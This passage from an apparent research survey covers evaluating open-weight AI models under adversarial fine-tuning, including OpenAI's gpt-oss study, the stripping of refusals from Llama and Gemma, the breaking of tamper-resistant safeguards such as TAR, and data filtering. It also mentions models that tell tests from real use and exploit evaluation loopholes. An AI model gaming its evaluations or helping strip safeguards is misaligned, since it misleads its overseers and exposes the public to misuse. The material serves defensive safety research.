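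Most of the published Llama-3 models stayed below 0.05 regardless of size, but Llama-3.3-70B complied much more often than the others even with its safeguards in place. A developer who tested only the published versions would have seen little or no increase in risk as the models got larger, although the danger without safeguards was growing. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen-2.5.

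The scores are better for comparing models than for judging how dangerous any one of them is. A model that knew no biology would still guess about a quarter of the answers correctly, so at 95% compliance it would score about 0.24. Compliance and knowledge are also measured on different sets of questions, and the knowledge questions are harmless in themselves. If models do worse on dangerous questions, the score overstates the danger. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge this. They know of no test that pairs realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could itself be a security risk.

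They also found that fine-tuning models to remove refusals usually lowered the quality of their answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Another way of removing refusals left the quality almost unchanged. A tester who tried only fine-tuning might wrongly conclude that an attacker has to accept a worse model.

Larger models are also harder to test. The toolkit could not modify the 405-billion-weight Llama on the team's eight H100 accelerators, so the team wrote separate code to fine-tune a compressed copy.

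### The steps of a worst-case evaluation

These experiments mostly recovered what models already knew or would otherwise have refused to say. A full worst-case evaluation also tries to make the model better at dangerous tasks. It has six steps:

1. Choose the harms. Testers should pick areas where misuse could be severe and where attackers currently lack some ability the model might supply. Tse and colleagues call these abilities bottleneck capabilities. The report on the test should list the areas left out and give the reasons.
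2. Choose the adversary's budget and skill. This means stating how much money, hardware, data and expertise the adversary has. Because a professional team can modify a model and republish it for everyone else, the average user is the wrong choice.
3. Supply tools and scaffolding. The model should get the tools from the inventory that bear on the harm, and more than one scaffold. If attackers could try a task many times, so should the testers. They also need to block web pages that contain the answers.
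4. Train the model further under controlled conditions. One purpose is to stop it refusing and another is to improve its skill in the chosen area. Testers should work on isolated machines, restrict access to the new weights and never publish them. If the model is still improving when the budget runs out, its maximum lies higher than the result.
5. Compare the result with baselines, such as human experts, models that people can already download, and a closed model whose level of risk is known. The comparison models should get the same tools and training if the testers can afford it.
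6. Report the uncertainty. Besides the margins of error, readers need to know which methods the testers tried without success and which they did not try.

Outside testers need access to the weights for this work, since they cannot carry out the fourth step through an ordinary chat service.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models due for release, in biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement because they judged the model far from dangerous there and did not expect a little more training to change that. Their main reference point was the framework's "High" level, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological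 threats.

The researchers assumed an adversary who was technically skilled, could collect specialised data and had a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods, and few adversaries with that budget would have had better ones.

The researchers trained the model in two ways. The first, anti-refusal training, rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its performance on general science questions. The second aimed to raise its skill in one area. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialised data, some of which covered finding errors in laboratory protocols, the task on which it was furthest behind human experts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a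 player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

The main closed baseline was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below the High level. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent an attacker who gets around a hosted model's safeguards. The open-weight baselines for biology were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

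| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |

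The fine-tuned model was still worse than the human experts at finding errors in protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average across these tests, the fine-tuned versions scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Taking the most common answer from many copies of the model did not improve the results further.

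Training helped much less in cybersecurity. On professional-level challenges that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of the training data, the score rose slightly, but the increase was within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss beat o3. The team also built five simulated networks in which a model had to link many steps of an attack. Every model, including o3, failed on all five unless it received hints.

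Refusals and browsing explain much of the difference between the two areas. Removing refusals and adding the browser produced most of the gain in biology. In the cybersecurity tests, the original model never refused, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. The model failed mainly because it managed its time badly, misused tools or abandoned promising approaches too early. Other training and sampling methods added at most four percentage points.

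Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of some software might be able to make that many. That many attempts on someone else's live system would probably attract attention.

They concluded that a release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them, and that the added risk was small. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The company also considered threat models, available safeguards, and other evidence.

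The study is good evidence of what a well-equipped team could get out of gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, but weaker evidence of the most that anyone could. The team used fairly small training sets and simple scaffolds, and did not try to restore the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered from the original training data. It also did not retrain the other open-weight models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. That bias runs against the claim that the release added little, so it does not weaken the claim. But it leaves open whether a more determined adversary could have brought gpt-oss itself closer to the High level.

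### What later models did to the baselines

Developers have since published much stronger open-weight models than those in the study. If Raschka's estimate of a three-month lag is right, the best of them is well past o3, a model from the first half of 2025. His comparison concerns general ability. In cybersecurity, the *Open-weight models* page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists a report of 29 October 2026 that Z.AI's GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes. The attacks would have needed only one click from a victim.

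Published fixes help an attacker find the flaw, and this test differed from OpenAI's, so the scores can't be compared directly. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models were well below expert attackers and struggled to carry out complex operations from start to finish. Despite the limits of the comparison, a developer can no longer assume this is true, even of open-weight models.

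A late-2026 model that scored below o3 would probably add little to what people can already download. If it scored above o3, its developer would still have to compare it with current open-weight models to find out how much it added, and with a fixed threshold to find out whether it had reached the High level.

The gpt-oss result is also dated because people can now combine the same weights with scaffolds and training methods newer than those available in August 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the model's downloads from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. OpenAI has no reliable way to withdraw those copies if a new method makes them more dangerous.

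### How much testing is enough

Few developers can repeat everything OpenAI did, and many models do not need such extensive testing. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that existing practices fail to account for the distinct risks of open weights because their designers mostly had closed models in mind. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches for open-weight models.

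Proportionality also depends on the burden of testing. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) considers rules that oblige developers to evaluate their models, and identifies three problems for researchers. They need to determine the least information a test must provide to be suitable, find less burdensome tests that are equally effective, and reduce the burden of testing without losing information. The paper recommends that researchers publish each test's burden alongside its effectiveness, so that others can compare tests.

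Che and colleagues found that tampering took fewer resources than the leading input attacks and uncovered more of what a model could do. In OpenAI's biology tests, removing refusals and adding a browser accounted for most of the improvement, while taking a vote among many copies of the model added nothing. A small developer could reasonably begin with these two changes and test further only if the results come close to a level that would affect the decision. This order may not be best everywhere, since it rests on one study of one model, and the same two changes achieved very little in cybersecurity.

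Tse and colleagues would set the amount of testing by comparing the model with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that equals them should go through standardised tests, and one well below them needs only simplified evaluation. This rule is easy to apply and spares small projects a heavy burden. But the best closed models keep improving, so a model that would have required an outside audit in one year might qualify for simplified tests two years later, although it could do the same harm. The rule works better if any model near a fixed danger threshold also gets the full test, whatever its rank.

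Testers can reasonably stop when no plausible result of a further test would change the release decision. Another month of work probably wouldn't change it for a small model that, even after retraining, remains far less capable than models people can already download, but it might for a large model that falls just short of the threshold.

Earlier tests also become outdated when the developer changes the model. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the later stages of training, the architecture, the tools and agent abilities, or the form of release. A developer who tested a hosted model and then decided to publish its weights would therefore have to test again, even if the weights had not changed.

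### What developers publish

Developers have published little testing of this kind. Paskov and colleagues reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all the proposals they number PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

Dombrowski and colleagues had reached a similar view in July 2025. Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but did not report its methods or results. Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 gave low rates of compliance with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy, but Alibaba apparently had not tried to remove the model's safeguards. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1 or its other models.

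In 2026, the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk that people could use it for harm as well as good. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, selected security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered a programming interface, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. In their joint framework, Z.AI and Concordia AI call worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release, but the framework contains no test results for GLM-5.3 or any other model. The staged release does not show whether anybody retrained the model, or how capable it became if they did.

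Moonshot published scores for K3 with and without tools and in different scaffolds. These scores help an outsider judge how much the tools and scaffolds add to the model's abilities, but they do not measure what an adversary could add by training it further. Neither these scores nor Z.AI's description of its evaluation process can replace a worst-case test with published results.

OpenAI's 2025 paper remains more useful to an outside reader than either, because it describes the assumed adversary, the comparison models, the failed attempts and the main limitations. A reader can disagree with the budget or the choice of tests and still use the results. OpenAI reported this without publishing the altered weights, and it described the training only in general terms. Developers who fear helping attackers therefore have good reason to leave out procedures, but little reason to withhold all their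 results.

The lack of published tests also has less suspicious explanations. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk for FAR.AI, Casper said that developers have been slow to adopt tampering tests and that researchers have not settled which ones are best.

### Tools and methods that do not exist yet

Testing is useful because a model that already fails with today's methods will not become safer later. But a released model will still be available when new tools and training methods arrive, and no developer can foresee all of them. Developers therefore need to make some allowance for later improvement when they interpret a good result.

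Engineers make such allowances routinely. Che and colleagues point to buildings, which have to withstand several times the load that their users are expected to place on them. For AI models, Tse and colleagues recommend a lower danger threshold for open weights than for a hosted service. If s* is the highest score in the worst-case evaluation, T is the score at which the risk becomes unacceptable and m is the margin, the developer would release the model only if

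s* + m < T

The developer has to estimate the margin m from past improvements. Moonshot's figures for K3 show why small margins are risky. Access to Python alone added 18 percentage points on ZeroBench. If Moonshot had tested the model without tools and allowed ten points for later improvements, the gain from this one ordinary tool would have exceeded the margin by eight points.

The small gains in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests would also be a poor guide. A better scaffold might correct the model's bad time management and clumsy tool use. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which scaffolds that tracked progress and delegated subtasks improved performance. A developer should therefore look at why a model failed as well as by how much. A model that lacks essential knowledge is further from being dangerous than one that has the knowledge but keeps running out of time, even if their scores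 are equal.

A margin protects against gradual improvements similar to earlier ones, but not against a sudden advance larger than m or harms that nobody tested. It also fails if the score is misleading. Tse and colleagues warn that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Nobody knows how many points on a biology test correspond to a given increase in the chance of an attack, whereas engineers can express a load and the strength of a beam in the same unit.

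A wider margin also blocks the release of models that would have done more good than harm, including some that defenders could have used. With a wide enough margin, no capable model would pass. The developer should therefore say how long the margin should last and which developments would use it up, and repeat the test when one of them occurs. If the model then exceeds the threshold, the developer can warn hosting companies and defenders and reconsider the next release, but people will keep the copies they already have.

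## Judging which safeguards survive release

A developer whose model proves dangerous in a worst-case evaluation may still want to publish it with a safeguard against the danger. The safeguard should count in the decision only if it keeps working once the developer has lost control of the model. That depends mainly on whether the safeguard is part of the service around the model, was trained into the weights, or comes from limiting what the model learned in the first place.

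### Where safeguards sit

Filters, monitoring, rate limits and account bans are part of the service through which a model is offered. They limit what a system has the opportunity to do and, as Dombrowski and colleagues note, cannot bind people who hold the weights. Casper and colleagues think a filter published alongside the model can still be very valuable. It helps a company that wants one for its homework app, but a user who doesn't want the filter can leave it out. Licence terms likewise don't stop a user who is willing to break them.

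Refusal training changes what a model tends to do. A released model keeps this training, but it also keeps the ability to do what it was trained to refuse. Developers use unlearning to reduce what the model is able to do, but in most tests the knowledge was only hidden and could still be recovered.

Filtering the training data keeps a body of knowledge out of the model from the start. The model is less capable in that area, and an attacker has to teach it what is missing. A developer can get a similar result by training the sensitive knowledge into a separate module and leaving that module out of the release.

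| Safeguard | What it acts on | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, monitoring, rate limits, bans | Affordances | Stays with the service |
| Refusal training | Propensities | Travels, but users can remove it cheaply |
| Unlearning | Absolute capabilities in theory, often only propensities in practice | Travels, but the knowledge often returns |
| Filtering of training data | Absolute capabilities | Attackers must supply the missing knowledge |
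| Withheld module | Absolute capabilities of the published version | Lasts while the module stays secret and attackers do not replace it |

### Refusals

In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to its report as carried in The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model answered questions that the original had refused to answer. In further tests by the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, modified models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. These tests show a change in the models' propensity but don't measure their capability, because an answer can be wrong.

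The creator of the software the newspaper used said people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it, which had been downloaded 13 million times. The figures are his own, and one person may account for many downloads. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. *Enkla verktyg tar bort chattbotarnas restriktioner*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports that Google described the problem as a known technical challenge for open models and that Meta did not comment.

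According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may also be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because their providers monitor and control use.

Refusals still have some value. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish average-case safety, which concerns ordinary users who might remove a safeguard by accident, from worst-case security against people who set out to remove it. Ordinary users are better off with a model that refuses dangerous requests as released, but the developer should assume that refusals provide no protection against a deliberate attacker.

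### Unlearning

Che and colleagues recovered unlearned knowledge in their tampering tests, and so did work cited by Tse and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. Tse and colleagues add that even successful unlearning may not be enough for a model that learns well from its prompt, because a user can supply the removed knowledge in the prompt.

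Qi and colleagues propose a useful test of whether a model has lost its knowledge of a subject. If further training on data that contain nothing about the subject enables the model to answer questions about it, the model must have had the knowledge all along. Several methods meant to remove information fail this test, including the two that Qi and colleagues examined most closely.

### Tamper-resistant training

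Some researchers have tried to make trained-in safeguards hard to remove by simulating tampering attacks during training. The best-known attempt is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024).

TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, this is a form of unlearning that pushes the model's internal representations of hazardous text towards random values. The second phase then repeats a short cycle:

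1. The training program copies the model and attacks the copy with 64 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous material.
2. It measures how well the attack worked.
3. It adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well, while penalising any loss of ordinary ability.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 of these cycles. In symbols, they looked for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

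where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is small when the attacked model still lacks the hazardous knowledge, and L_retain is small when the unattacked model keeps its other abilities. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. Calculating exactly how a change in θ would alter the result of a whole attack is very expensive, so the program treats the attack as a fixed change added to the weights.

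The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded large errors in the attacked model, the model learned to make its errors rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, and then it recovered. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, meaning predictions spread as evenly as possible over the possible next words.

They tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the models' accuracy on multiple-choice tests of weapons-related knowledge, where guessing scores 25%, and on general knowledge. The middle column shows the best of four other methods.

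| Field | No defence | Best other method, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The scores after attacks are averages over all the attacks. TAR did far better than the alternatives, but it lowered the model's general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a commercial model. A version of TAR for refusals achieved less. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training.

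### What the re-examination found

Qi and colleagues reran three of the TAR developers' own attacks on the biology model those developers had published. The developers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and one partially succeeded, with about 45% accuracy. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random variation, and the best run of each reached more than 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The originally reported figures fell within the range of the five runs, so the developers had not misreported their results. But the wide variation between runs matters because an attacker can repeat an attack until it succeeds.

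Other small changes to the tests made a large difference. An early version of TAR scored no better than guessing in the standard question format, but above 45% when testers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format. A later version fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Training the model further on material that TAR's developers had meant it to remember, with no hazardous texts, also restored much of the hazardous knowledge.

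The second method in the study, RepNoise, trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful material into noise. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on 10,000 harmful examples. But in some reruns, the protected model became about as harmful as an unprotected one. Training on just 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behaviour.

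Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works largely by making an attacker's training unstable at the start, which is close to the flaw its developers tried to avoid. They also object to how the developers counted attacks. An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 training steps and tests against 28 adversaries, while the later version claims hundreds of steps and 26 adversaries. In biology, 20 of the 28 adversaries used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so an average over many similar attacks can be falsely reassuring when a few of them succeed.

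The re-examination leaves open whether tamper-resistant training can work. Some attacks did become harder, and the best TAR model in the tests by Che and colleagues held up much better. The difference mostly shows how much a durability score depends on the model and attacks tested. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight AI, still describes TAR as promising, though early-stage and technically demanding. That is a fair description of the research, but it does not give developers a reason to rely on TAR in a release.

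### Filtering the training data

If removing knowledge from a model is so difficult, it may be better never to put it there. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing texts related to biological threats from a training dataset, then training language models from scratch on the rest. Their models have 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens.

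The filtering pipeline first checks every document against a list of specialised terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. About 92% of the documents pass this check. Any document with two or more listed terms goes on to a classifier, a small language model trained to tell hazardous texts from ordinary biology and other writing. The classifier estimates how likely the document is to be hazardous, and the pipeline discards documents above a set threshold. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 accelerators, and the classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

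O'Brien and colleagues tested a strong and a weak filter. The strong filter discarded every document that the keyword check had flagged, which removed 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of the documents in the last phase of training. The weak filter differed only in the last phase, where it also used the classifier and so discarded 4.96% of the documents. Both filters erred on the side of removing too much, and Casper and colleagues note that many harmless documents were removed. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated areas when they tested physical common sense, comprehension of longer passages and 53 academic subjects outside biology. A developer whose users include biologists would also want to know how well the model still handles legitimate biology.

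They also measured more carefully than most. On WMDP-Bio, the usual test of this knowledge, a model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and used a second format that never presents the options together. Because the test can be guessed this way, the 45% that Qi and colleagues got by reformatting the questions could partly reflect good guessing. The results above 60% are harder to explain that way.

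The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text. Earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless text, which quickly undid the other safeguards in the study, did not restore the missing knowledge. An attack on a model's internal values raised its multiple-choice scores but not its scores in the second format, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack mainly improved the model's guessing.

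This is the strongest published evidence for any safeguard that travels with the weights, but the attacks tested were small. Each took about 17 hours on two accelerators, which would cost about $340 even at $10 per accelerator-hour. Wallace and colleagues, in their tests of gpt-oss, assumed an adversary with a seven-figure budget. Such an adversary would also have to find suitable texts, which may be harder than paying for the computation. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. Filtering makes an attack harder, but nobody has measured by how much.

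### When the missing knowledge comes from outside

A filtered model can still use hazardous information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. A search tool could supply such texts automatically.

The researchers found that circuit breaking, a further round of training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, partly solved this problem. Models trained this way did badly even when the prompt contained the answer, and combining circuit breaking with filtering protected better against several kinds of attack than either did alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text in the prompt. The researchers also tried to strengthen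 filtering by training models on deliberately false documents about biology, but found no convincing benefit.

How much this limit matters depends on the information. If a person could find it with a few minutes of searching, the model adds little. The concern is greater when the sources are scattered or difficult and the model helps by combining and explaining them. The tests did not measure this kind of help, because each question came with a single short text that made the answer trivial.

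Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the available studies that it can durably limit a model's knowledge of entire scientific fields, but that it works less well for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity and willingness to comply with harmful requests. Cybersecurity is harder to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering can also fail because it is done poorly, and Casper and colleagues interpret the work of Wallace and colleagues as showing that the filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective. Larger models may need more thorough filtering because they can infer facts from scattered hints. A developer may also discover a filtering mistake only after finishing an expensive training run.

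### Modules that stay with the developer

A developer who filters out virology loses it for everyone, including vaccine researchers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to keep it in a detachable part of the model. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive field to every layer of the network. The output of such a layer is

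h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where E₁ is the main block, which is always active, and each of the other E's is a module that the developer switches on (m = 1) or off (m = 0).

During training, a text on virology always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only some of the time, so knowledge of virology collects in the module. The developer can delete the module before publishing the weights and keep a complete version for approved laboratories. Roland and colleagues suggest doing this for open-weight releases but did not try it in one.

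The researchers compared GRAM with filtering by estimating how much of a normal training run would produce the same performance. A ratio of 1 means that a model performs as well in a field as one trained on everything, and 0.6 means that it performs like an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. In a first experiment on children's stories, GRAM scored an average of 0.95 on the topics it was supposed to keep, against 0.96 for filtering. On one topic it was supposed to lose, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. These last two scores are high because most of what a small model learns from any text is general language, which it can also learn from other text.

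With real texts on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, GRAM again came close to filtering, and it resisted fine-tuning much better than an unlearning method. When only half of the training texts had labels, GRAM did better than filtering, with a ratio for unwanted fields of 0.60 compared with 0.85. A filter misses unlabelled virology texts, so the whole model learns from them. In GRAM, much of that knowledge still seems to collect in the virology module.

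Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights and found that removing unwanted knowledge worked better in larger models, but they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. Their attack used about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many as the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, and they say it represents a limited adversary. They do not know whether the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant would preserve the separation. The cost saving also depends on how many versions the developer wants. GRAM produced five versions for roughly the cost of one, while filtering needed five training runs, but a developer who wants only a public version needs only one filtered run.

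*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to leave restricted abilities in the published weights but lock them with a secret key. The key is a list of swaps that rearranges about 5% of the weights. Without it, the model runs in its public form. The developer trains both arrangements together from the start, then teaches the restricted abilities only to the rearranged model while penalizing any change in the public one. This adds about 5% to the cost of training.

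The method worked on harmless substitutes for dangerous skills. A model with 650 million weights learned Spanish, and separately learned to follow instructions, only in the form that requires the key. A model with 180 million weights recalled all 400 invented facts with the key and none without it. El Feghali and colleagues report that the lock resists fine-tuning and a leak of part of the key. But if the whole key leaked, everyone who had downloaded the model could use the restricted abilities, and the developer could not change the lock on their copies. A withheld module could leak too, but until it did, the public would have only the remaining weights to work with.

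| Defence | Largest model | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, retested by Qi and colleagues | 8 billion weights | 1,000 training steps | Attackers recovered most of the knowledge |
| Filtered data, O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Substantial resistance, unless attackers also supplied the information |
| Withheld modules, Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | About 0.5 million tokens | Close to filtering |
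| Secret key, El Feghali and colleagues | 650 million | Fine-tuning and partial leaks of the key | Resistance, according to the developers |

Kimi K3 has 350 times as many weights as the largest model in this table. Tse and colleagues mention research on mathematically verifiable limits for AI models, but nobody has demonstrated such limits at the scale of leading models either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes tamper resistance a key goal of research on training data. It also warns that some models might enable acute misuse, even with safeguards, if their developers published the weights.

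### What a developer must show

A safeguard is worth as much as it lowers the result of the worst-case evaluation. If s₀ is the highest score that attackers reach without the safeguard and s₁ the highest they reach with it, using the same budget and tools, then

credit = s₀ − s₁

TAR's developers reported an average biology score of 35.2% after attacks, against 70.5% for the undefended model, which suggests crediting the safeguard with about 35 points. With the best runs of Qi and colleagues, the credit falls to about 10 points or less. A developer that cannot show all of the following should assess the release as if the safeguard did not exist.

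1. The safeguard is part of the published weights, or consists of something missing from them. Measures that exist only in the developer's service earn no credit.
2. The claim specifies an adversary, including the money, data, skill and types of modification available. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of a safe, which may certify that it withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.
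3. The tests go beyond harmful fine-tuning. They include harmless fine-tuning, prompts, changes to the model's internal values, and combinations of these. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study of three small open-weight models, points out that users who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights at all.
4. The testers repeated each attack and reported the best result for the attacker as well as the average.
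5. People who knew how the safeguard works tried to break it, and at least some of them had no stake in its success.
6. If the developer claims that knowledge is absent, the model fails several kinds of question that it cannot answer by guessing, and training on unrelated material does not bring the knowledge back.
7. The developer tested the model with the missing information in its prompt and with a search tool, and counted whatever it could then do.
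8. The report gives the cost to useful abilities, including harmless questions in the same field.
9. The evidence comes from the model due for release, at full size and after all its training. Results from a smaller model justify trying the method on the larger one, and no more.
10. If the safeguard depends on a withheld module or a key, the developer can say who holds it, how they protect it, and what people could do with the published weights if it leaked.

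## Comparing the risk of release with the risk that exists anyway

A model may do dangerous things in a worst-case evaluation, have no safeguard that would survive release, and still add little to the danger people face. Those who would misuse it may already have something as good. **Marginal risk** is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. For one kind of misuse it is

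M = H(with the release) − H(baseline)

where H is the expected harm in a year and the baseline is the situation with which the assessor compares the release. The expected harm has three factors:

H = attempts × success rate × damage per success

A release can raise any of them. Nobody can measure them well for most kinds of misuse, so assessors have to argue from partial evidence about how large M is.

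### Six steps, worked through for cyberattack

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out what such an argument needs. They adapted their method from threat modelling in computer security and worked it through for automated searches for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can exploit. The six steps, with their answers as of February 2024, are:

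1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, individual hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws automatically.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing break-ins. They need only one usable flaw, whereas defenders have to deal with all of them.
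3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders run the same tools to find flaws first, and they layer their protections so that one failure does not expose everything. Some organisations pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had automated the search with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether these relied on open models. Closed models were not clearly safer, because a provider cannot easily tell an attacker looking for flaws from a programmer doing the same.
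5. Consider how easily defenders could respond. Language models had already extended the reach of OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzer, and Google used them to explain malicious files to users of its VirusTotal service.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. It also assumed that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence.

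Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk here as low, but the same steps led them to call it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long produced such images with Photoshop, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had generated more than 100,000. But people can run open image models on a phone or laptop, and some were fine-tuning them to depict particular victims. Once someone shares a fine-tuned model, others need hardly any skill to use it. Because nobody can withdraw the models after release, Kapoor and colleagues looked to action against the fine-tuned versions and the sites that spread the images as a defence.

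Kapoor and colleagues also applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. For example, some researchers had warned that open language models give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information is on the internet, and two studies from early 2024 found that language models did not significantly improve access to it. An incomplete study may still be right, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, but it does not by itself show that open models have raised the risk.

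### The case for caution

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept that openness has done more good than harm for most software and for AI so far. They argue that this will stop being true of some highly capable models. Their concern is extreme risks, meaning serious physical harm or disruption of essential services, for instance through biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. They thought the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough to pose such risks.

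Publishing the code of ordinary software tends to help defenders more than attackers, because many people can find and fix the faults. Seger and colleagues expect the reverse for highly capable models, because attackers can disable the safeguards, train in new dangerous abilities, and learn of weaknesses they would not easily have found otherwise. Defenders need more time and money to study a fault in a model than one in a program, and they often have no simple way to fix it. If the developer produces a safer version, malicious users have a reason not to install it.

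Later experiments support much of this, especially the point about safeguards. But most of these reasons concern what attackers gain from the weights, and the conclusion also depends on what defenders gain. Kapoor and colleagues similarly criticized the cybersecurity part of the paper, saying it gave no account of the existing risk, no evidence of marginal risk and no statement of uncertainties.

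Researchers disagree partly because they compare release with different things. Seger and colleagues mainly compare it with structured access, in which people use the model through a service the developer controls. In the cyber example, Kapoor and colleagues give more weight to the tools attackers already have. A release could add little to those tools and still be more dangerous than a hosted version of the same model.

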